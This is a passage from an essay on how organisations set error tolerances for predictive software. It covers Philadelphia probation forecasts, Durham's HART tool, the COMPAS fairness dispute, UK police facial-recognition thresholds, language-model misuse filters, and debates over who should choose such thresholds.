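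The scoring rule also affects what counts as success. In the ImageNet competition, a model made five guesses for each photograph and got full credit if one matched the recorded label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct. Five sensible guesses about a picture of a dog in a street could count as an error if none was the recorded breed. The organisers allowed five guesses partly because about a fifth of the photographs had more than one plausible label, so the rule had an epistemic purpose despite these flaws.

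A low score is just as hard to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used surveys of 4,242 American families, starting from a child's birth, to predict how the child's life had turned out by age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. These scores might mean that nobody can predict such outcomes, or that the teams needed more families or better questions. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found one child who had done better at school than predicted because of support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered.

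Whether to collect more data, build another model or give up on prediction therefore depends on why the scores were low, which is still mainly a factual question. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat using a score in a decision as a separate matter. Justifying that use requires showing that the decision rule reflects how good or bad its results are, treats different groups fairly and has no harmful side effects. A higher score alone can't establish any of these.

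### Accuracy and interpretability

Developers may also have to choose between a very accurate model and an interpretable one, meaning one where people can follow how it reaches its answers, for example because it uses a few simple rules. Large neural networks usually aren't interpretable. Biddle counts this trade-off among those that reflect values. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that developers can sometimes resolve it on epistemic grounds alone, and say they know of no proof that it exists in general.

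One solution is to find a model that is both accurate and understandable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compared COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, with a model made of three rules that used only a person's age and number of past crimes. The simple model was just as accurate. A court choosing between them on these two qualities alone would have no reason to prefer the one it couldn't understand. Grote and Buchholz note that this solution works best when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, and less well for images. Even for images, developers have built a network that classifies lumps in mammograms by comparing parts of each image with typical examples, and it is nearly as accurate as the best opaque models.

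The other solution applies when one quality clearly matters more. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses to check in the laboratory, so Grote and Buchholz think they should use whichever version predicts best. This is convincing for AlphaFold, but the choice doesn't rest on accuracy alone. Scientists can put accuracy first because they want predictions more urgently than an explanation and can check the predictions another way.

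A clinic may have neither solution available. Suppose an opaque program finds 165 of the 200 ill people in the screening example, and an interpretable one finds 160 with the same number of false alarms. The clinic might prefer the interpretable program if doctors caught more of its mistakes because they could see how it reached its results. If doctors found 170 ill people with its help and only 166 with the opaque program's, the clinic could choose it for the sake of accuracy. The experimental evidence that interpretability helps in this way is mixed. In some experiments, people who used interpretable models made no better decisions and failed to notice the models' mistakes, though Grote and Buchholz caution that most participants weren't experts.

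If doctors find five more ill people with the opaque program, an argument for the interpretable one has to appeal to something other than accuracy. Patients may want to know why the clinic sent them home, and a defendant may want to check whether a court's software has counted the right number of past crimes. The accuracy figures measure the loss, but whoever chooses the program still has to decide whether giving people reasons they can check is worth five missed illnesses.

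## How organisations have set error tolerances in practice

Probation departments, courts, police forces and AI companies have had to decide which mistakes to accept from software that affects people. Some recorded who made the decision and why, and a few later changed the error tolerance they had set.

### A probation department that chose its own ratio

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people. Most officers had 150 to 200 cases and saw each person about once a month. A very small number of these people would go on to kill or try to kill someone, and the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help identify them. It wanted to give them closer supervision and extra services, such as therapy and help with job skills, rather than send them back to prison.

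In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) forecast whether prosecutors would charge a person with murder or attempted murder within two years. They built a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Only about 1.1% of people in the data faced such a charge, so a forecast of "no" for everybody would have been right about 99% of the time. A conventional statistical model did almost exactly that, flagging two people out of 30,000 and getting one of them wrong.

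The researchers asked the department's officials how the two kinds of error compared. The officials thought it was very serious to miss a future murderer. False positives didn't trouble them much, because the main loss would be the cost of extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that missing a future murderer was ten times as bad as a false positive.

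This was a conscious judgement about harm, and it depended on what the department planned to do with the people it flagged. Berk and colleagues admit that many people would think there were far too many false positives if flagging led to punishment or restraint. Yet Philadelphia's judges had already asked for the same forecasts to help decide bail, where a false positive could keep someone in jail. The officials' ratio would not automatically suit bail decisions, because they had chosen it on the assumption that a false positive does little harm.

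The researchers tested the model on 33,190 people whose records they had not used in training. It flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 faced a charge and 2,193 did not, and it missed another 198 who did. That made it about 93% accurate, whereas flagging nobody would have been about 99% accurate.

Berk and colleagues adjusted the model until it made roughly ten false positives for every false negative, and they treated this as a cost ratio of 10. But the balance of errors is not the same as the cost ratio, because it also depends on how common the outcome is and how good the model is. The clinic's middle rule, for example, makes about 12 false positives per false negative but is the best rule at any cost ratio from 6.5 to 49. In Philadelphia, if a false positive counts as one unit and a false negative as ten, the model's errors on the test cases total 4,173 units, compared with 3,450 for flagging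 nobody. The model is the better choice only if missing a murderer is at least 15 times as bad as a false positive. The officials might well have accepted that ratio, given how little they worried about false positives, but it isn't the one they gave.

### When the ratio met the caseload

In 2009 the department began to run a forecast for every new case. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the three models it used, one after another. Each model sorted cases into high risk (at least one serious new offence within two years, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime), moderate risk (only less serious offences) and low risk (no new offence).

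The officials had again started from a ratio of ten to one. An early model built on that ratio put far more people into the high-risk group than the department could supervise. Its managers had spent weeks studying staffing levels and concluded that they could handle about 15% of the caseload as high risk. The researchers built three models before the group was small enough. The last, which went into use in November 2011, produced 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives in the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second and report a final cost ratio of about 2.6.

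The officials probably lowered the ratio because they had found out how many people they would have to supervise at ten to one, not because they had come to think a missed violent crime was only a quarter as bad as before. Staff size largely determined the tolerance, just as having only 300 follow-up appointments would determine a clinic's threshold.

The same limit influenced the definition of a serious offence. The department could have included burglary and simple assault, or looked five years ahead instead of two, but either change would have increased the number of people who counted as serious offenders. With a five-year horizon, they would have made up more than 15% of the caseload, so the model would have had to produce more false negatives than false positives, which the department considered unacceptable. The officials therefore kept one judgement about harm, that false negatives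 should be rarer than false positives, and based their other choices on practical limits.

Barnes and Hyatt also ran the final model on cases from 2001, which they had not used to build it. It identified only 35% of those who committed a serious offence within two years, compared with 61% in the original data. But 45% of the cases it rated as high risk led to a serious new offence within eight years, so some of the "false" positives were people who offended after the two-year forecast period ended.

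### Durham's custody tool

Geoffrey Barnes later helped Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, build a similar model called HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool). Officers would see its forecast when deciding what to do with an arrested suspect. A forecast of moderate risk could make the suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*).

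Durham's police force decided for itself how to weigh HART's errors, and it considered the worst to be a forecast of low risk for somebody who then committed a serious offence. Barnes told the University of Cambridge that the real power of machine learning lies in deciding which errors to avoid most. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, tested HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013, before the tool was in use, and compared its forecasts with what the suspects did over the next two years (*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, 2016).

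The table compares HART with the two Philadelphia models. Its last column gives the cost ratio above which using the model has a lower total cost than putting nobody in the top risk group.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | False positives per false negative | Better than flagging nobody above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, murder (test cases) | 2,193 | 198 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
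| Philadelphia, serious offences (2011) | 11,700 | 4,468 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Durham, serious offences (2013 cases) | about 1,820 | 834 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In 108 cases, HART made the error Durham feared most, a low-risk forecast for someone who went on to commit a serious offence. It made the opposite error, a high-risk forecast for someone who committed no offence at all, in 332. Urwin concludes that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst case, because only 2.4% of the low-risk forecasts ended in a serious offence. That is correct, but it leaves out the moderate-risk forecasts. HART gave 726 of the 1,765 cases that led to a serious offence a moderate rating, which could make someone eligible for Checkpoint. Counting both low and moderate forecasts, it missed almost half of the cases that led to a serious offence.

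The balance of errors also changed without anyone deciding to change it. In the data used to build HART, the high-risk category had 2.8 false positives for each false negative. In the 2013 cases it had 2.2. Recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham at the time, and the model, trained on data from earlier years, missed more of the serious offenders. An organisation that sets a tolerance only when it builds a model may be operating with a different one a few years later.

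Urwin also asked custody officers to make their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. The officers rated 6% of the suspects as high risk, compared with 15% for HART. Of the suspects HART rated as high risk, the officers gave the same rating to about one in ten. Nobody yet knew which suspects would reoffend, so the comparison can't show which forecasts were right, but it suggests that the force had built a tool considerably more cautious than its officers.

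Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, later proposed a checklist for police algorithms. Its questions cover whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives and, if the tool takes a precautionary approach to false negatives, what justifies that approach. Durham used HART until 2021. According to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*, published by the campaign group Fair Trials, the force stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements.

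### COMPAS and two ideas of equal treatment

In Philadelphia and Durham, people argued about how many errors of each kind to accept, but the best-known dispute about a criminal justice algorithm was about who bears the errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that scores defendants from 1 to 10, in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as "high risk" and compared them with later arrests. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures in this table, except for the last row, which can be calculated from them.

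| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| High score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a high score (predictive value) | about 63% | about 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS software was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as similar White defendants to have a high score. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same thing for everyone. For example, about the same share of Black and White defendants with a score of 8 were arrested again.

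Both sides had their figures right, and an invented example shows how that can happen. A tool gives each defendant one of two scores. In both group A and group B, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are later arrested, so the tool is perfectly calibrated for each group. But the base rate of later arrest is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
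|---|---|---|
| High score, later arrested | 450 | 150 |
| High score, not arrested | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, later arrested | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, not arrested | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

Because Group A has a higher share of risky people, more of its members get a high score. In both groups, 40% of high scores are wrong, so Group A has more false positives. It also has fewer people who are never arrested, so a larger share of them are wrongly given a high score.

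The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the base rate, v the predictive value and m the false negative rate. Out of N people, the tool correctly flags N × b × (1 − m). For every correct flag it makes (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and dividing the wrong ones by the N × (1 − b) people who are never arrested gives

**false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)**

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (v) and the same miss rate (m) but different base rates (b), their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2016. Long notes that Hunter and Schmidt had described much the same conflict in 1976.

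A court could still equalise the false positive rates by treating the groups differently. In the example, it could lower group A's rate to 14% by detaining only about 179 of the 750 people with high scores. The other 571 would go free, although they are exactly as likely to be arrested as the people the court detains in group B. Long thinks this is the wrong remedy. For Long, a procedure is fair to individuals if its threshold gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might wrongly harm, and people with the same risk should then be treated the same. To test the rival idea, Long imagines a court that uses the scores to give money to people at high risk of arrest instead of detaining them. To equalise false positive rates, this court would have to require much higher scores from Black defendants than from White ones.

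Long's objection to defining fairness as equal false positive rates is strong, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, and Long doesn't claim that it does. The software can learn only from arrests, not from crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will reproduce that disparity.

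Johnson reads the dispute as a new version of the argument from inductive risk. This reading has some merit, because ProPublica looked at the errors from the position of a harmless defendant and the company looked at them from the position of a judge reading a score. The proof shows that no tool can fully satisfy both when base rates differ, but it doesn't show which to satisfy. The company had a respectable epistemic reason to want scores that mean the same for everyone, but it also needed a moral premise to conclude that its software was fair.

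### A threshold that British police raised and then lowered

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or doorbell, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns possible matches whose similarity score is above a threshold. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month.

Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs had learned of bias in the software from a review in September 2024. It was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, but reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents,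 the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias, but had also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500, but these figures count right and wrong matches together. If most of the 10,500 missing results were pictures of the wrong person, the police lost little and innocent people gained, whereas if most were correct, the higher threshold let many suspects go unidentified. Weighing the two errors would require knowing how many wrong matches the change prevented and how many correct ones it removed, and neither number can be worked out from the percentages that the forces complained about.

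The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software for the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. According to the technology news site DIGIT, when the person searched for was not in the database, the software wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the laboratory found significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.8. Wilding and Boffey report that at some settings the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell them which threshold was in use.

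The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stressed instead that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database. The department acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups. Its main defence was that a match is intelligence and not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at every match and find other evidence before they act. The Home Office also said that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant differences between groups at suitable settings, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

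Other public bodies were less satisfied. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, criticised how the technology had been introduced.

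The Home Office's defence has the same form as the Philadelphia officials' reasoning. If somebody catches a wrong match before it causes harm, a false positive does little damage and a low threshold makes sense. This defence depends on a factual claim, that somebody does catch wrong matches, and the inspectorate reported on this in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, says inspectors found investigators who did not know that a match was only intelligence. Some had made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Up to November 2025, forces had reported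 no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a wrong match.

A week before the inspectors' findings came out, the government announced new legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use such technology.

Police also use live systems, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to a parliamentary briefing from POST, the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 with a threshold of 0.6, and all but ten were correct. Those ten errors are 0.5% of the alerts, but the briefing gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% because it divides them by the number of people who walked past the cameras. Neither percentage measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

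### Misuse filters on language models

AI companies set thresholds for filters meant to stop people from using language models to do harm. A false positive hinders someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a security engineer testing an employer's network or a student asking about a virus. A false negative may help someone attack a network or release a virus.

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good filter stops will be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,000 harmless requests, or 56 for each dangerous one it catches. If the company lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 97 and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it will stop about 15,000 more harmless requests to catch seven more dangerous ones, or over 2,100 for each.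 The company should lower the threshold only if it thinks missing a dangerous request is more than about 2,100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

How many requests a filter should flag depends heavily on what happens to them afterwards. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone with a harmless question usually loses less by getting the weaker model's answer than by getting a refusal. If the loss is a tenth as large, the cost ratio is ten times as high, and the threshold formula justifies flagging many more requests. But the loss won't be small for everyone. The security engineer may need an ability that the weaker model lacks, and a flaw left unfixed as a result could harm other people too.

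A company can have commercial reasons to avoid either kind of error, since wrongly blocked customers may leave and a disaster could ruin it. An outsider could not tell from the threshold alone whether the company had set it to protect the public or itself.

### Ethical reasons, operational reasons and defaults

The Philadelphia officials chose their first ratio for an ethical reason and gave it up for an operational one. British police chiefs raised a threshold to reduce bias, which is an ethical reason, and lowered it to get more leads, which they described in terms of "operational effectiveness". Ethical and operational reasons can overlap. Police want leads because leads help them catch people who hurt others, and the chiefs could have defended the lower threshold on those grounds. Philadelphia's probation department had to work within the 15% limit, but whoever set its budget could have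 paid for more officers.

In Ward's terms, documents like these are evidence of motivating reasons. They can show that a designer or official considered harm, as one group in Philadelphia did when it named a number. That example shows that people make such judgements in practice, not only in philosophers' reconstructions. It is weak evidence of how common they are, because an organisation that has thought carefully about its errors is more likely to leave a record than one that never changed the software's default setting. The closest example here to a default is the shift in HART's errors in 2013, which was discovered only because Urwin went back and counted them.

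Cases like these can't settle whether an error tolerance *requires* an ethical reason, however many there are. If every organisation had cited only staffing and convenience, a follower of Rudner could still say that none of them had justified its tolerance, and a sceptic could say that citing harm to victims was unnecessary even if they had all done it. The cases don't test Levi's position either, because it is about what to believe, and the people who set these tolerances were deciding whom to supervise, whom to investigate and whose requests to refuse.

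## Who should decide how accurate is accurate enough

Officials in Philadelphia and police in Durham chose their own error tolerances, but many engineers work to an existing standard. Levi thought that people who commit to shared canons of inference need not make any further value judgements. On that view, an engineer who meets an agreed standard might have no ethical question left to answer. But somebody chose the standard, and the engineer may simply have adopted that person's judgement about which errors matter.

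### Conventions that let researchers trust one another

Research fields have long had conventions of this kind. The 5% significance level owes much of its popularity to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called it a convenient limit in 1925. Physicists applied a "five sigma" rule to the Higgs boson, which requires a signal at least five standard deviations (a measure of random variation) above what they would expect without a new particle. The physicist Louis Lyons argued in 2013 that one level doesn't suit every search. He suggested three sigma for some unsurprising results, which means random variation alone would produce a signal at least that strong about 1 time in 740, and more than eight sigma for a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light.

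A convention can be useful even if its exact level is arbitrary. Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, used this point to explain what is wrong with biased studies. Industry-funded researchers had tested bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen, even though the chemical is toxic because it resembles oestrogen. If every standard of evidence depends on values, the companies could reply that they were more worried about losing a useful product than about missing a danger. Wilholt answered that research is biased when researchers break the conventions of their field to make a preferred result more likely.

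In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt (2015) explains why the aim of finding the truth can't determine these conventions by itself. Researchers want a method whose positive and negative results are both usually right. They also want it to produce many definite results for a given amount of work, which Wilholt calls its power. Medical researchers who accept only large randomised trials will get more reliable results but fewer of them. To choose a balance, they have to judge how valuable a correct result would be and how bad each kind of error would be.

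A single figure for reliability would not remove the need for this judgement because, as in the screening example, a method that detects no cases can score higher than one that does. Wilholt points out that a good rapid HIV test, given to everyone in Germany, would be slightly less accurate than a fake test that always came back negative.

If each researcher chose their own balance, others would struggle to interpret the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories each test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. One uses a 5% significance level and reports 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones. The other uses a 20% level and reports 90 true discoveries and 180 false ones. Of the first laboratory's "significant" results, 36% are wrong, compared with 67% of the second's. If all researchers used the same level, readers wouldn't have to guess how much risk of error each one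 had accepted.

Members of a field don't have to agree with the value judgements in its conventions, but Wilholt writes that they must "act as if they endorsed them". A convention could have set many other levels and still allowed researchers to trust one another, so the choice of level is partly arbitrary. The level also represents the field's rough compromise about how serious mistakes usually are in its kind of work. An engineer who follows such a convention therefore inherits a value judgement.

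That judgement may not suit the engineer's product. Hospitals benefit from a shared way of reporting missed cases and false alarms because it lets them compare programs from different companies. They benefit much less from a shared threshold, because a hospital that can offer quick follow-up scans and one with a six-month waiting list can reasonably choose different thresholds using the same test results.

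A convention can also be bad. Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, objects that Wilholt's definition of bias misses flawed conventions that happen to suit industry, because a company can follow such conventions faithfully. Ohnesorge thinks that the need for coordination justifies a convention only provisionally, until researchers can test how well it works. For software, testing could reveal that a customary benchmark leaves out the hardest patients and so makes every program look better than it is. Such evidence is a good reason to change the benchmark, but it doesn't determine how many missed patients are too many.

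Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that following a convention doesn't keep a researcher's own values out of a decision. Researchers can always break a convention, and Winsberg thinks they do so when enough is at stake, so keeping to it reflects a view that the stakes are low. This conclusion depends on an unusually broad definition of people's values as whatever preferences we must assume to make sense of their decisions as rational, whether or not they are aware of them. By this definition, an engineer who never thought about a default setting has made a value-laden choice, but we learn little from this about the engineer's reasons. Winsberg's point matters more in practice when the engineer can see that a standard doesn't fit the product, because keeping to it is then plainly a choice.

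### Judgements inherited from the past

Asking everyone to reconsider every standard they rely on would be absurd. Magnus gives the example of someone who glances at a lamp and sees that it is on. If this person first had to weigh the consequences of being wrong, they would need beliefs about those consequences, then about the consequences of being wrong about them, and so on without end. Magnus concludes that a belief can strike a reasonable balance between truth and error even if the person who holds it never thought about the balance. A hospital technician can responsibly report blood results without knowing what trade-offs the equipment's makers accepted.

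Magnus uses Per Wikman-Svahn's term "value inertia" for the way old trade-offs persist in a community's established practices. Some inertia is useful, since a laboratory that kept questioning its instruments would get nothing done. But a trade-off that was once sensible may become unacceptable when people's values change or when they use the instrument for a new purpose. Magnus therefore thinks institutions need the means to revisit old trade-offs.

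Magnus also describes software that reflects nobody's values, because engineers cut corners to meet a deadline and marketers then assured customers that it was unbiased. The customers can't inspect the program, so they can't know what risks they are taking. Asking them to be more careful would do little good. It makes more sense to ask the company how it dealt with the risk of error.

### Making the company answerable

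The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argued in 2019 that companies should answer for the mistakes of the algorithms they develop. She considers it unethical to leave mistakes ungoverned, though a mistake itself need not be unethical, since every way of making decisions produces some. Someone must be able to identify mistakes, judge whether they are acceptable, and correct them. When a company designs the product, it largely decides who can do this.

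Besides false positives and false negatives, Martin counts it as a mistake when an algorithm uses information that has no place in a decision, such as a defendant's father's criminal record, even if its answer turns out to be right. Which type of error people most want to avoid can also change within one process. An employer may want few false negatives when choosing people to interview, to avoid overlooking unusual candidates, but few false positives when deciding whom to hire.

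Martin recommends that developers help users identify and judge mistakes by showing each result in context, for example by comparing a defendant's score with those of people who committed the same crime. Developers should also help users correct mistakes by letting them challenge a result and use what they find to change later results. A company that does both shifts much of the responsibility to its users, while one that sells a program nobody can question takes that responsibility on itself. Martin also thinks that the more a decision matters in people's lives, the smaller the algorithm's part in it should be.

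One of Martin's cases shows why being able to question a result matters. An automated background check attributed another person's damaging record to Catherine Taylor, so the Red Cross rejected her job application. The same false record counted against her when she applied for federal housing, but this time an official doubted the match and looked into it.

Martin gives three reasons why developers have these duties. Developers are often the only people who can build a way to catch mistakes into the software. By choosing to sell software to courts or hospitals, they join in the work of those institutions and take on the norms of that work. And governing mistakes is part of doing a developer's job well, just as Rudner thought making value judgements was part of a scientist's job.

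This account of who should answer for mistakes is convincing, but it gives only a general idea of how many to allow. Courts have a norm against convicting innocent people, and doctors usually prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer, but neither norm specifies how much worse one error is than the other. A company could also use the framework to escape blame by adding an override button and then holding users responsible for every mistake they don't correct. The radiologists who followed an AI system's wrong suggestions were free to reject them, so the formal power to correct a mistake is not enough to make someone responsible for it.

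### Conditional advice

Developers might avoid choosing a tolerance by telling users which one follows from the users' own values. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Schurz recommends this approach for scientific advice in general. Scientists shouldn't tell people what to value, but they can say which means best achieve a given end, and with what side effects. Their advice then takes the form "if you accept this goal and think it is worth these side effects, do that."

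Schurz's main example is a town that may suffer an earthquake. Staying at home costs nothing if there is no earthquake, but has a high cost, H, if there is one. Leaving has a lower cost, L, in either case. If p is the probability of an earthquake, staying has an expected cost of p × H, so people should stay only if

**p < L / H**

This agrees with the threshold formula for the clinic. A false alarm causes a loss of L. Staying during an earthquake causes a loss of H, which is H − L more than the loss from leaving. The threshold is therefore L / (L + H − L), which is L / H.

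If the probability of a disaster is 1%, scientists can advise evacuation for anyone who thinks being caught at home would be more than 100 times as bad as leaving. At 0.5%, the threshold is 200 times. Schurz suggests that a mother with children might leave while a farmer with livestock might stay, and that neither would be making a mistake.

Schurz thinks that scientists who conceal a risk by simply saying "safe" take a decision away from the people who may die. The L'Aquila earthquake shows the danger of making that decision for them. Before the earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian town in 2009, experts had met to assess the risk, and residents received a message that all was clear. In 2012 a court sentenced six experts and a government official to prison. The experts said they had never given a categorical all-clear. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted them but upheld the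 conviction of the official, who had given the public the all-clear message.

The developer of the screening program could similarly advise the clinic to use the middle rule if a missed illness is between 6.5 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and the loose rule if it is worse than that. The developer can calculate both figures from test results, without an opinion about the clinic's patients. This advice is also easier to use than a bare probability, because it shows the clinic which rule its values imply.

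Winsberg doubts that experts and users can exchange values so neatly. If you ask an expert whether you can cross a road before a truck arrives, the answer depends partly on the truck's speed and partly on how the expert weighs a delay against your death. The expert may be unable to say how much each contributed. Winsberg thinks scientific models contain so many decisions of this kind that nobody could list the values behind them.

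Winsberg gives the example of a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa that divided drinkers into five wealth groups. Dividing them into ten would have shown how the policy affected the poorest tenth separately from the next tenth. Someone who cared most about lives saved might think this detail would distract from the policy's benefits, while someone who cared most about poverty would want to see it.

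The objection is weaker for the last step of a classifier, choosing the threshold. Once the scores are fixed, the threshold formula completely separates the probability of illness from the relative harm of the two kinds of error, so the developer can calculate the threshold for any ratio of harms. The objection is stronger for earlier steps, such as choosing the outcome to predict. A developer who advises a health system to "use this threshold if a missed patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm" has already decided what counts as a missed patient, and may have used medical costs as the measure of illness. Developers can extend conditional advice to a few such choices by showing the results of each alternative, but not to hundreds.

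It also assumes that users know their own cost ratio. The Philadelphia officials gave a ratio of ten, then accepted a model with a much lower one when they saw the resulting caseload. It may be better to show users how many missed cases and false alarms are likely at several thresholds before asking them to commit to a ratio.

### Choices for the public

Conditional advice leaves open who should choose the values. In the L'Aquila example each family can decide for itself, but a police force needs one threshold for everybody it searches for. Schurz thinks democratic majorities should make collective decisions about values. His example of bad practice is from December 2020, when Germany's national academy of sciences called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. That was a judgement about how much freedom to give up for health. A year later the academy set out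 two options, so people could reject the one it preferred without rejecting the science.

Betz has the same concern about unelected experts who build their values into advice. The objection applies at least as strongly to engineers, who are also unelected and whom most users couldn't name. An engineer may have thought carefully about how to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms and still have no authority to make that choice for a whole population. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that wanting science to benefit society is itself a reason against asking individual scientists to weigh social consequences.

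The political argument is a good reason not to leave the choice to whoever writes the code, but it doesn't keep value judgements out of software. A program that must answer yes or no needs a threshold, and the argument only affects who may set it. Parliaments can't debate every threshold. They can decide whether police may use facial recognition, or set a limit on wrong matches, but they have to delegate most of the details to people with technical knowledge.

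Majorities can also accept errors that mostly harm other people. Johnson points out that a false "high risk" score may do more damage to a Black defendant than to a White one, because the American justice system already treats Black people worse. A majority that rarely faces this error might underestimate that damage. Most democracies protect individuals from some majority decisions, and defendants would need similar protection.

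Surveys give some idea of what the public would choose. In 2000, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues published a survey of 479 American women about breast cancer screening. Of these women, 63% thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Most would therefore tolerate many false positives, but the number they would accept varied by a factor of at least 20.

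These figures are not cost ratios, because finding a cancer doesn't always save a life. Suppose early treatment at the clinic saves one life for every ten additional ill people found. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one adds 49 false alarms for each additional ill person found, or 490 for each life saved. At least 63% of the women would presumably think that reasonable, even if they disagreed about larger numbers.

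The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023), by Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, reports surveys of more than 10,000 Americans in which most people considered a false conviction and a false acquittal equally bad. A sizeable minority thought the false acquittal was worse.

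The surveys covered different harms, so they don't contradict each other. A woman who is screened faces both errors herself and can compare them as risks to her own life. Someone asked about trials may be comparing harm to a defendant with harm to a future victim, and may expect never to be either. The surveys suggest that no single weighting of the two errors would represent public opinion across medicine and criminal justice, and that people disagree widely even within one field. A court would also face a hard question about whether to follow public opinion, since few lawyers would abandon the presumption of innocence because most people told a pollster that the two errors were equally bad.

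### Review boards and disclosure

Johnson would give part of the decision to ethical review boards, modeled on the institutional review boards that must approve research on human subjects at most American universities. Those boards exist because individual scientists had made bad decisions about the people they studied, which angered the public. Johnson thinks machine learning has spread through society without a comparable safeguard. Campaign groups do valuable work, but they can't force a company to cooperate.

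A board could look at each use separately, which Johnson considers essential. James Johndrow and Kristian Lum designed a method for predicting reoffending that equalises the spread of risk scores between Black and White defendants. They chose this deliberately for criminal justice, because arrest records reflect biased policing, and left the final decision to policymakers and ethicists. Applying the same rule to men and women would be harder to defend, since women commit fewer crimes overall. Someone who belongs to several groups may also need an assessment that a general formula can't provide.

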